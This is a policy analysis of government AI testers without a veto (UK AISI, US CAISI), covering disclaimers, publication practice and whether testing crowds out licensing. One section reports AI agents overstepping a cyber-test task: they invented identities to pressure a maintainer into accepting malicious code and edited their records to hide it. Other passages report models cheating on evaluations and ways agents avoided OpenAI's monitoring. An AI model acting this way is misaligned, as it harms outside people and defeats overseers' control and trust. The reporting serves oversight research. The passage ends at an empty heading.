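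A more recent experiment tested a qualification about the evidence itself. In *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025) showed each of 2,239 American adults one of four labels for the same fish oil. Large trials have found that fish oil supplements do not prevent heart attacks and strokes. Even so, 53.9% of the people who saw a label with no health claim thought the product was likely to lower the risk of a heart attack. The share was 62.5% among those whose label said "supports heart health". A third label said "may reduce risk of coronary heart disease" on the front and, in smaller type on the back, gave the FDA's required wording that the research was "supportive, but not conclusive". Of the people who saw it, 60.3% expected a benefit.

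The two claims differ in wording, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the small print. But compared with seeing no claim, seeing the qualified label still raised expectations nearly as much as seeing the unqualified one. The labels made no significant difference to people who already took fish oil. They mattered most to people without settled habits, and almost everyone is in that position when a new AI model comes out.

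### Words and grades

Qualifications prevent misreading better when they sit next to the claim and describe how strong the evidence is. In 2007, the FDA's *Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims* tested this by dividing 7,440 adults from an internet panel among 124 versions of a product label. Each participant saw the front of one food or supplement package and rated the scientific evidence behind its health claim from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong). Some labels qualified the claim in words, while others graded it from A (best supported) to D (worst supported).

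The table shows how the average rating changed compared with the same claim without a qualification, as reported in the FDA's results from the *Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims*. The FDA tested two D-level claims for each type of product.

| Level of evidence | Words, on foods | Words, on supplements | Grade, on foods | Grade, on supplements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −0.83 | +0.31* | −0.23* | +0.52 |
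| C | −1.35 | −0.68* | −1.22 | −1.13 |
| D | −1.60 and −2.59 | −1.32 and −0.69* | −2.22 and −2.58 | −1.62 and −1.02 |

\* Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

The qualifying words worked as the FDA intended on food labels, where people rated weaker evidence lower, but they worked inconsistently on supplement labels. Grades worked best for helping people tell the levels of evidence apart. But a B on a supplement made people think the evidence was stronger than if the label had no qualification, evidently because they took B as a good mark when the FDA meant it as a reservation.

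The qualifications had much less effect on how likely participants thought the product was to reduce the risk of the disease. On foods, the wording for levels B and C lowered people's opinion of the evidence but barely changed their belief in the benefit. Only the D-level wording reduced that belief. A grade of B raised expected benefit by almost a full point on foods, and a D on a supplement did not lower it. People can apparently accept that the evidence for a claim is weak and still believe it.

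If AISI described a model's safeguards as moderately strong, some customers would probably take that as praise. If it warned that its testing had been brief, customers might agree that the evidence was limited and still think the model safe. Grades might help a company choose between two models, since they made differences between levels clearest. But AISI would have to grade every model on a common scale, which comes close to the certification it thinks the science cannot yet support.

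Average ratings can also hide how many people misread a claim. Murphy tested print advertisements with qualified health claims, including one for a fictitious antioxidant vitamin whose evidence deserved a C grade. On average, consumers rated the evidence correctly, but about two-thirds of them rated it as more or less certain than it was, and their errors cancelled out. Murphy found that qualified language can make a significant difference, but none of the disclaimers conveyed that the evidence was seriously limited. These results suggest that mild wording would not convey the seriousness of a tester's grave finding.

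### The word "breakthrough"

The closest experiment to the problem of a government-tested label concerns the FDA's term "breakthrough therapy." Since 2012, the agency has been able to give this designation to a drug for a serious condition when preliminary evidence suggests that it may be substantially better than existing treatments. In everyday English, however, a breakthrough is a proven advance. Until 2015, every FDA press release announcing the approval of a drug with this designation used the word "breakthrough."

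Krishnamurti and Fischhoff, of Carnegie Mellon University, along with Schwartz and Woloshin, recruited 597 Americans online for *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (2015). Their average age was 36. More than half had a degree, according to AJMC's *Dissecting the Patient Perception of FDA's Breakthrough Designation* (2015). Everyone read a short news item about a newly approved lung cancer drug that had shrunk tumours. The researchers invented the drug's name, Zykanta, but took the facts from a real drug, according to the trial's registration, Dartmouth Health's *FDA "Breakthrough Drugs"*.

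One group read only the facts, including the criteria for the "breakthrough" designation but not the word itself. The second group's version added the word "promising", and the third's called the drug a "breakthrough". The last two groups read "breakthrough" with an explanation adapted from the label that doctors see. According to The Hospitalist's *Word choice affects public perception of drugs*, the explanation noted that nobody had established an improvement in survival or symptoms, and that continued approval "may be contingent" on further trials. The final group's version used "is" instead of "may be".

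Adding the word "breakthrough" to the bare facts raised the share of readers who thought the drug was very or completely effective from 11% to 25%. It also raised the share who thought the evidence was strong or extremely strong from 43% to 63%. "Promising" had almost the same effect, at 23% and 59%, so a more modest word did not solve the problem.

The explanation helped too. Among people who read "breakthrough" without it, 31% wrongly believed the drug had been proven to save lives. That share fell to 16% with the tentative explanation and 10% with the firmer one. Both reductions were statistically significant. With only about 120 people in each group, the gap between 16% and 10% could easily be due to chance, so the trial is weak evidence that firmer wording works better.

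The cancer explanation worked much better than the supplement disclaimer, probably because of its content. It addressed something patients want to know, whether the drug helps people live longer or feel better, while the disclaimer describes what an agency has not done. The explanation also appeared in the same short text as the claim. The explanations in Schwartz and Woloshin's earlier trial, which also changed some people's choices, shared both features.

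But the lesson did not carry over to the next drug. At the end, the researchers asked all participants to imagine a potentially deadly illness and choose between two newly approved drugs. One was a "breakthrough" drug. The other had shown early promise but had not been shown to improve survival or symptoms, which is roughly what the designation means. Medical Xpress' *Word 'breakthrough' dramatically affects perceptions of a new drug's effectiveness* (2015) reports that 92% chose the "breakthrough" drug.

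Two of the five groups, or about 240 people if the groups were equal, had just read an explanation of how little was known about a breakthrough drug. Only about 48 participants in the whole trial chose the drug without the breakthrough label, so even if all 48 had read the explanation, four-fifths of the people who read it still chose the drug with the label. The question was hard, though, because it listed the weaknesses of one drug and not of the other, and someone who had learned about Zykanta would not necessarily guess that the same doubts applied to a different breakthrough drug. People who hear about AI models face the same difficulty, because each release comes with its own announcement and any caveat they read earlier was about a different model.

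Professional training did not help much. In a similar survey of physicians, 94% chose the "breakthrough" drug over one that matched the definition, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *What do doctors know about FDA drug approval standards* (2016). *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards*, a survey of 225 pharmacists, found that they could answer questions about the designation correctly, but many were unfamiliar with its implications and might overestimate the drugs' benefit.

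In an editorial published with the 2015 trial and quoted in Fierce Pharma's *JAMA*, Ross and Redberg argued that Congress and the FDA should stop using words like "breakthrough" altogether and ask for better evidence instead. The FDA defended its press releases as factual. Woloshin took a middle position in The Medicine Maker's *Breaking Bad Language*, recommending neutral terms, figures for benefits and side effects, and open discussion of what is still unknown.

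### What would reach someone reading about an AI model

Under Ross and Redberg's approach, AI developers would stop mentioning government testers in public. That would remove the label, but also some of the most useful information about the models, such as Anthropic's disclosure that AISI jailbroke Fable. NIST's approach, which restricts advertisements but not technical reports, is better, though even that could have discouraged Anthropic from mentioning the jailbreak in its launch post.

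The experiments support putting a short, specific statement beside the claim. "AISI does not certify models" resembles the supplement notice, and most people will probably skip it or assume it is there for legal reasons. A sentence such as "AISI got past some of the safeguards within hours, and it had no power to stop this release" is closer to the explanation in the breakthrough trial. It describes the product and includes the fact people are most likely to get wrong. No experiment has tried such a sentence on a government-tested label for AI, and the results for drugs suggest that it would correct some readers and leave many others mistaken. The effect would be even smaller outside an experiment, because participants are paid to read the material, unlike readers of system cards.

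AISI has written good qualifications. Its warning against using the Fable results to compare safeguards was specific and appeared beside the finding, but Anthropic had no obligation to repeat it in later statements. A qualification in a 300-page document protects only the people who open the document, because others repeat the claim without it.

Disclaimers may be more effective in court than in the market, because lawyers and judges read the document. AISI's disclaimers could count against a developer in court much as the FDA's letter to Medtronic did in *Lohr*. Qualifying the findings is therefore a fairly good answer to the claim about courts, but at best a partial answer to the claim about the public.

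AISI could ask developers to agree, before it tests a model, to include an AISI-approved sentence in any public mention of the test. But a developer that dislikes the sentence can decline the test. Anthropic declined testing for Mythos 5.1, though nobody has made the reasons public. A statute that applied to every developer that mentions a government test would not depend on developers' cooperation.

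No rule like section 23 clearly covers statements about AI testing. AISI's disclaimers describe its own role and do not restrict what companies may write. NIST's advertising rule may not extend to CAISI's work and has no stated penalty. A developer that falsely told American customers that CAISI had approved its model could face action under ordinary deceptive-advertising law, but that law is poorly suited to true statements that leave a false impression. The Trump administration's voluntary framework might include terms on publicity, but the customers those terms would be meant to protect have no way of knowing about them.

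## Whether withholding or publishing findings answers the charge

Even if nobody reads a tester's caveats, the tester can still choose what to publish. It can announce that a model did badly, which should prevent any impression of official approval, or it can say nothing about such a model, which leaves the developer with no official praise to quote. Defenders of testing without a veto can therefore argue that AISI and CAISI have power over a model's reputation, though not over its release. This argument holds only if the institutes are free to publish and readers understand what their silence means.

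### When silence is a warning

Suppose again that 10% of models are dangerous, that the tests catch 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly fail 5% of the safe ones, and that developers release everything. If the tester publishes every result, a reader can put the chance that a model is dangerous at about 2.3% if it passed and 64% if it failed.

If the tester publishes only good results, a reader who knows that it examined a model but sees no result can work out that the model failed. The risk is again 64%, so silence is as strong a warning as a published failure. Silence also lets the tester avoid describing a weakness that attackers could use.

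But few readers know which models a government institute has tested. Suppose the institute tests half of all models, chosen without regard to how dangerous they are, and readers know only that. Out of 4,000 models, 2,000 go untested, and 200 of those are dangerous. Of the 2,000 tested, 250 fail, and 160 of those are dangerous. The institute says nothing about the untested models or the ones that failed. Of these 2,250 models, 360 are dangerous, so as far as a reader can tell, a model the institute says nothing about has a 16% chance of being dangerous. That is somewhat higher than the 10% for models in general, but only a quarter of the 64% for models that failed.

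| What the tester publishes | Risk after silence, if readers know it examined the model | Risk after silence, if readers know only that it examines half of all models |
|---|---|---|
| Every result | Does not arise | 10% |
| Only good results | 64% | 16% |
| Only bad results | 2.3% | 6.4% |
| Nothing | 10% | 10% |

The warning weakens quickly when some models go untested. If the tester examines a fraction *t* of all models and publishes only good results, the risk for a model with no published result is (0.10 − 0.02*t*) / (1 − 0.875*t*). Even if the tester examines 90% of models, that risk is only 39%. Secrecy or a shortage of staff has a similar effect if it keeps good results unpublished. If half of them go unpublished, the risk for a model that readers know was tested, but whose result was not published, is 16% instead of 64%.

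If a tester publishes only bad results, its silence is reassuring. A developer could truthfully tell customers that the government had examined its model and raised no objection, and the customers would be right to find that reassuring, provided the tester published every bad result. If it withheld half of them, the risk when nothing was published would be 6.4%, but anyone who trusted it to publish them all would still assume 2.3%.

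Silence is therefore a clear warning only if the tester examines nearly every model and normally publishes its good results, and readers know this. Neither institute works this way. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, but its blog index, *Updates on AISI's work*, lists only three posts up to then whose titles or summaries name the commercial models evaluated. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026 and published a handful. Because silence is normal, it gives readers no reason for alarm. The institutes also have no pass mark, so readers could not tell which results counted as good.

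A developer can also still talk about a tester's opinion when the tester stays silent. Anthropic cited CAISI's praise of Fable's safeguards, and because CAISI then said nothing, Anthropic's account of that opinion was the only one available.

### Who decides what the public hears

Developers can reasonably ask for some confidentiality. They often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and a detailed report on a jailbreak would show attackers how to repeat it. But a tester can report that it broke a safeguard, and how long that took, without explaining the method. AISI reported its findings on Fable this way, and the public could read them at launch because Anthropic chose to include them in its system card.

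CAISI's agreements with developers don't seem primarily intended to inform the public. When it announced the latest ones in May, CAISI (2026) wrote that they support information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and the government's understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. They also allow for testing in classified environments. That same month, Transformer reported, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation, which left outsiders with even less information.

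Voluntary access gives developers a second kind of control. A tester that publishes something damaging may not get the next model, and it knows this when it decides what to publish. This looked like a possible explanation when Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI, a few weeks after the institute reported the model family's misbehaviour. A different explanation emerged on September 24, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior White House official justified the request by saying that these were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic appeared to have complied.

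This makes retaliation by Anthropic less likely, but it also shows that AISI's access depends on a foreign government as well as on the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had launched three models on September 22, two days before the report. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The White House then changed its mind, although no law had changed in either country. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), cited an October 11 report that developers could again give AISI early access without offending the administration.

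### The American halt

The clearest case of control over publication involved administration officials rather than a developer. On June 9, a week after President Trump signed his order on AI and security, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (Gil, 2026) summarised the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources and linked the instruction to fears that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

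Those fears would justify keeping some details secret, but they do not explain a pause on all reports. In a June 30 letter, Republican senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish its research where possible (*CAISI Letter*, Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that the research helps American companies that build models and benchmarks. He also noted that under the June order, the NSA director decides when officials share the classified assessments with AI developers. If the director decides against sharing, even the company that built the model may not learn about the flaws the government found, and so could not fix them.

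By November the institute had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent head. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two former officials as saying that the administration had recently asked the institute's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money and prominence. Both could happen, but even with more money, an institute that needed White House approval to publish could not reduce the credibility of a release the White House favoured.

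The administration has been just as secretive about the voluntary testing framework it completed in August. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had not disclosed the tests' metrics at that point. Protect Democracy, the nonprofit that had sued for information about the framework, reached an agreement with the government in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework ever lets a tester publish a bad result or lets a developer advertise a good one.

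### What CAISI still publishes

The Associated Press's report that the institute had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. NIST has continued to list new releases from the institute, including guidance on responding to incidents during training and testing. Since the halt, it has also listed assessments of three models made by Chinese companies, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

CAISI and AISI assessed Kimi K3 quickly and in detail. The developer, Moonshot AI, released the model on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27, after which anyone could run it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on July 23, reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting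 any of this. A company deciding whether to use Kimi K3 could therefore read an official warning before the planned release of the weights.

The same assessment contains much less about American models. The most capable ones reached 28.5 steps on average, but the text does not name them. The testers had also switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so readers learn that Kimi K3's safeguards failed but not whether the American ones would have held.

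Some of CAISI's findings on Chinese models are favourable. In July, NIST (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 might be harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. In November 2025 CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. But its reports often compare Chinese models unfavourably with American ones. In a 2025 release headed "Shortcomings and Risks", CAISI said DeepSeek's models lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. These findings may all be accurate, but a government that publishes the weaknesses of foreign models and not those of domestic ones gives domestic developers a favourable comparison without the risk of an unfavourable report.

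This pattern could be political, since criticism of Chinese products suits the administration. It could also arise because CAISI can download open-weight models without asking anyone, so it has no access to lose and no agreement to honour. CAISI's past record favours the political explanation. Its predecessor and AISI tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release with the companies' voluntary cooperation, and still published joint evaluations of both models in late 2024.

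### What AISI publishes

AISI also depends on voluntary access, but it has published serious findings about named American models. It has done so more often since April 2026, when it reported on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. On September 28, four days after Politico reported the White House's request, it published a post titled "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations". A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will use. AISI found that Astra, an OpenAI model, did this more often than the company's earlier models.

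The hardest test of AISI's candour was an incident for which it was partly responsible. On July 28 its security staff noticed data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AI agents that were supposed to be attacking a simulated network had acted against real people on the internet. AISI shut down the tests within about an hour and published its *Incident Report* on August 4. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had gone beyond the task. Most of the misconduct came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

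AISI accepted some of the blame. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and it had no live monitoring that would have caught the behaviour sooner. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable unless the agent went beyond its limits. AISI acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider these choices as models improved, and it planned an independent review by METR.

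These admissions gave Anthropic an obvious defence, that a badly designed test had caused the bad behaviour. AISI's researchers addressed it in October by rerunning the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. UK AISI presented these results to the public on October 23 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

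Anthropic published its own analysis the same day. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it accepted the basic facts, stating that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. The company had already disclosed four other incidents in cyber evaluations built by an outside partner. It explained that a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet after the model was told it had no access. Developers will evidently admit to some embarrassing failures, and an official report gives them another reason to do so.

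This is good evidence that a tester without a veto can publish findings that hurt a developer's reputation. It is weaker evidence that publication answers the charge of lending legitimacy, because the findings came late. AISI's incident took place in late July, more than a month after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated September 3, so anyone who relied on AISI's website would have waited 25 days for its report on the model. A warning after launch can correct the model's reputation, but by then customers may have signed contracts, and the developer has already benefited from the government tester's name.

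We also can't tell what AISI has decided not to publish. Its blunt reports on Astra and Mythos 5 make it unlikely that developers can suppress whatever they dislike, but AISI may still have kept quiet about other models. AISI also earns trust by publishing its own mistakes, and the more people trust it, the more a developer gains from mentioning that AISI tested its model. That gain is deserved if AISI publishes every serious finding, but if it publishes only some, its good reputation makes its silence about the rest more misleading.

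### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Some private assessors now have clearer publication rights than CAISI. In *An update on independent evaluators*, a post from October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had much the same access as its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto publication. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

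OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, within an agreed scope. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter as much as a redaction, since it could keep a bad finding from the public until after the launch it concerns.

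METR has already used its freedom. In October it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, or acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. METR also wrote that examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. This is a good model for a government tester that has to keep secrets, because telling readers whether the withheld evidence is favorable prevents a redaction from making the product look better than it is.

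Two days later METR published a study of how OpenAI monitored the AI agents working inside the company. A METR researcher and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had tested the system for three weeks. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that, when their testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has since started to monitor those runs for its most capable models. This case fits the reply, because an assessor with no veto published bad results and the developer changed its practice.

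But METR has these rights because Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to them, and the companies could offer worse terms next time. The comparison is still embarrassing for the US government. Unlike METR, the government's own testers cannot publish their criticism of Anthropic, even though the government has far more leverage over developers than METR does.

### What compelled access would change

Parliament or Congress could require developers to submit every advanced model for testing without giving the tester power to block a release. The tester could then publish a harsh report on one model without risking access to the next, and developers could no longer submit their strong models and hold back the weak ones. Readers who knew about the law could also infer more from silence. If the tester in the earlier example published only good results, the risk they should infer from its silence would rise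 from 16% to 64%.

A British law would be harder to enforce than an American one. If the White House repeated its September request, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to choose between disobeying the British government and offending their own. They might respond by launching later in the UK, or not launching there at all. Compulsion could also make developers less helpful. A developer that does only what the law requires may provide the model but not the prototypes and regular meetings that OpenAI offered AISI in 2025.

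Compelled access would not have prevented the American halt in publishing. According to two of Transformer's sources, CAISI kept testing models throughout, so it had access but could not publish. Officials can also force companies to disclose information without passing it on to the public. On October 9, Trump's AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models, but customers cannot use those reports unless the government shares them.

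To answer the charge, a law would have to deal with publication directly. It could require the tester to publish a short result for every model by the day of its release, leaving out technical details that would help attackers, and forbid ministers or White House staff from blocking it. Car safety offers a partial precedent. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets national standards and crash-tests cars, but a manufacturer does not need its approval before selling a new car. Buyers can compare cars because the agency publishes good and bad results on a common scale. AISI and CAISI have no such scale yet, and car buyers have a stronger motive to look up results because they will ride in the car they choose.

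Requiring testing by law might even make the label more misleading. "Tested by AISI as required by law" sounds more like a permit than "tested by AISI" does, but the developer could still release a model that had done badly. If the law required testing but not publication, readers would have more reason to assume that somebody had cleared the model, without learning any more about whether it was safe.

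## Whether weak oversight reduces demand for licensing

The most serious part of the charge is that testing without a veto makes licensing less likely. If so, AISI and CAISI could find real flaws, report them candidly and still leave the public less safe in the long run, because their work would help keep Parliament or Congress from creating stronger oversight. This would be crowding out, in which the existence of a weaker policy reduces support for a stronger one.

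Some fall in support for licensing would be reasonable, because models become safer when developers fix the flaws that testers find, and the case for licensing weakens to that extent. Testing that crowds out support for licensing does harm only if support falls by more than the reduction in danger justifies.

### How testing could hold back a law

Testing might reassure the public. The American political scientist Murray Edelman argued in the 1960s that regulation often works as symbolic reassurance. In his account, an agency's existence persuades a large, unorganised public that somebody is dealing with a problem, so people stop pressing for further action, while well-organised companies keep watching what the agency does. The agency's staff need not intend this, and their work may be useful. CAISI, however, is probably too little known to reassure many Americans.

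Testing also gives opponents of licensing an argument. The James Madison Institute and an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner both cited CAISI's voluntary agreements as a reason to avoid mandates. This argument can work even if the public pays no attention, because a lawmaker who doesn't want to vote for licensing can point to existing tests.

Finally, developers may cooperate with testers to forestall a law. Egorov and Harstad, in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model a similar decision as a game in which activists can boycott a company. Without a regulator, being able to self-regulate hurts the company, because activists keep up a costly boycott in the hope that it will give in. When there is a regulator, the company self-regulates to head off public rules, and activists boycott it to bring those rules about.

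A developer might cooperate with testers to avoid licensing even if cooperation barely affected politics. Cooperation is worthwhile if it costs less than the licensing law would cost the developer, multiplied by the reduction in the law's chance of passing. Suppose that licensing would cost $1 billion in delayed sales and that cooperation lowers the chance of a law from 10% to 9%. The developer could then spend up to $10 million on cooperation without losing money on average. The figures are invented, but they show that a developer's eagerness for testing is poor evidence that testing does much to prevent licensing.

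Companies also have reasons to cooperate besides forestalling regulation. In the 1990s the US government created voluntary climate programmes when there was no serious threat of regulation. Companies that joined got modest benefits, such as information about other firms' projects and data on energy efficiency. AI developers get something more valuable from AISI, whose staff find flaws that the developers can fix.

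The timing of some agreements fits the idea that companies accept testing to forestall stricter oversight. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026, while the White House was considering a review system for new models. But Anthropic and OpenAI had let CAISI test their models since 2024, so the prospect of that system cannot explain why they started.

### Experiments on voluntary action by companies

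Most experiments on crowding out are about reassurance. The results that best support the critics come from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) asked American voters, activists and government officials about strict rules such as a ban on plastic food packaging. They then described voluntary steps companies might take and asked the same people again.

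In the question about cars, the proposed law would have required every new car to get at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020. Some people then read that all car companies had voluntarily agreed to a minimum of 50, while others read that the agreed minimum was 40, close to the average that existing rules already required. In other versions, only half of the companies had agreed. The remaining questions covered tuna fishing, genetically modified food, insecticides, plastic packaging and wind turbines.

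The table shows how far support for the strict rule fell, in points on a 0–100 scale. Each range covers separate estimates for the first, second and third issues people considered.

| Group | People | All companies take a strong step | All companies take a weak step | Half of companies take either step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group | 2,374 | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −1 to −3 |
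| Signers of a climate petition | 1,722 | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 to +1 |
| Government officials, 2015 | 923 | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 |

Voluntary action lowered support substantially, but only when the whole industry took part. In 2016 Malhotra and colleagues surveyed another 608 officials to see how many companies had to join. Support fell by 5 points or less when between half and three-quarters of companies joined, by 7 to 11 points when 95% joined, and by 12 to 16 points when all of them did. An industry that wants to prevent a law therefore has a strong reason to get the last few companies to join.

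The researchers found a similar pattern among 1,708 members of the public. Activists' support for regulation fell more when companies took a strong step than when they took a weak one, but the public's support fell by a similar amount in both cases. If people care whether every developer takes part in AI testing but hardly care what the testing achieves, a weak arrangement could reassure them almost as well as a strong one.

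In simulations described by Malhotra (2019), supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases if companies did nothing, 16% if all companies took a weak step, and 4% if all took a strong one. A modest change in opinion can have such a large effect when the two sides are almost evenly matched. When support for a law starts much higher, the same change may still leave a comfortable majority in favour.

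The surveys of officials are less informative about Congress than they appear. Only 9% of the officials contacted in 2015 completed the survey, and 6% in 2016. Most respondents worked in local government. Roughly 140 across both surveys worked at the federal level, and the researchers counted staff as well as elected politicians.

Being asked twice might also have led people to change their answers. Two more experiments in 2018, each with about 2,000 adults, tested this by asking some participants for their opinion only once. The effects were about the same, so repeating the question does not explain the result.

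A later study mostly failed to replicate the experiment's result. In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) also studied neonicotinoids, the bee-harming insecticides for which the earlier team had found the most crowding out. They too described industry-wide action, but found no significant effect in their full sample. Among participants who passed a check built into the survey, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points out of 100, and that result was only marginally significant.

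Kim and colleagues also tested real companies' promises in two experiments with more than 2,800 people in total. Reading about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for a law requiring deposits on bottles. In the other experiment, some people read about Walmart's efforts, endorsed by the environmental group Friends of the Earth, to reduce the use of neonicotinoids. Support for regulation was about 3 points higher among these people than among those who had not read about the efforts.

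The Walmart result suggests why the overall effect is small. People who read about the company's efforts were more likely to think that the problem was already being fixed, and those who thought so supported regulation less. But people who read about the efforts also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose regulation, and those who believed this supported regulation more. News that OpenAI works closely with AISI could similarly lead people to think that the danger is under control and that OpenAI could accept a stricter law.

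Dana and Nadler (2019) had already found, in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, that voluntary action can increase support for regulation. In two studies, announcements of corporate changes, such as a switch to cage-free eggs, could raise support for laws requiring the same practice, though the effect depended on people's politics. They reasoned that such news might make a law seem unnecessary, or might alert people to a problem that needed one. Kim and colleagues, who seem to have this work in mind, describe the increase in support as moderate and strongest among conservatives.

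The results may conflict because Dana and Nadler, like Kim and colleagues in their main experiments, studied action by individual companies, while the large falls appeared when a whole industry acted. A company that changes its practice shows that the change is feasible and makes its competitors look bad, but if the whole industry changes, there is less left for a law to fix. This does not explain the failed repetition, which also described action by the whole industry. The large effects may have depended on the period or the sample, so it would be unwise to assume that AI testing has effects of that size.

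### Experiments on mild policies and personal effort

A government's mild policies can also reduce support for its stronger ones. In six experiments, most of them about climate policy, researchers offered people a carbon tax and a "nudge", a mild measure that would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. In the first experiment, with 201 people, 70% supported the tax when it was the only option, but 55% did when they could also choose the nudge. Another experiment, with 802 people, described the tax as more painful, and the energy nudge reduced support for it from 45% to 26%. A nudge about retirement savings had no such effect, so people were not simply reluctant to choose two policies at once.

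Expertise did little to stop the nudge from reducing support for the carbon tax. The researchers also recruited 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had influenced policy in their jobs. Of those who considered the tax first, 76% supported it, compared with 59% of those who considered the nudge first. This is better evidence about policymakers than the surveys of mostly local officials. It suggests that people who understand policy can also be drawn to an easy substitute.

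However, telling people that the nudge would do little to reduce emissions seemed to remove the effect. In the last experiment, 70% supported the tax when they considered it first, and 60% when they considered the nudge first. When the researchers also explained the nudge's limits, 72% supported the tax, and support for the nudge hardly changed. The fall from 70% to 60% was only marginally significant, so the experiment does not firmly establish how well the explanation worked. Still, it suggests that AISI could protect support for licensing by telling people plainly what testing cannot do, without turning them against testing.

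People may also want less from the government when they feel that they have done enough themselves. *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (Kubota, 2017) describes an experiment by Seth Werfel, then a Stanford graduate student. He surveyed about 12,000 people in Japan, where a national campaign had encouraged them to save electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Half of them filled in a checklist of the energy-saving things they had done. This group was, on average, about 13% less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions than those who did not get the checklist.

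A checklist with just one very easy action had no effect on support for the tax. But people who ticked a box saying they thought recycling was important were 15% less likely to support the tax, though they had only expressed an opinion. This effect was largest among those who said they cared most about the environment. Werfel warned against drawing conclusions about committed environmentalists from a survey like this.

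Landcare Research's *Crowding out* similarly found, in a survey of 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand, that reading about the importance of individual action reduced support for climate policy in agriculture.

*Moderating spillover*, however, found little crowding out. Reflecting on one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. It reduced support only under certain conditions, one of which was that the policy's costs seemed to fall on individuals rather than industry. If this applies to AI, licensing should be fairly safe from this kind of crowding out, because developers would bear most of the obvious costs.

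*Is sustainable finance a dangerous placebo?* (2023) reports an experiment with a representative sample of 2,051 people in Switzerland, conducted around the time of a real referendum on a climate law. Giving people the opportunity to invest in a climate-conscious fund did not reduce their support for climate regulation, even though they seemed to overestimate how much good the fund would do. The public might similarly overrate government testing of AI models without losing interest in licensing.

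### What carries over to AI testing

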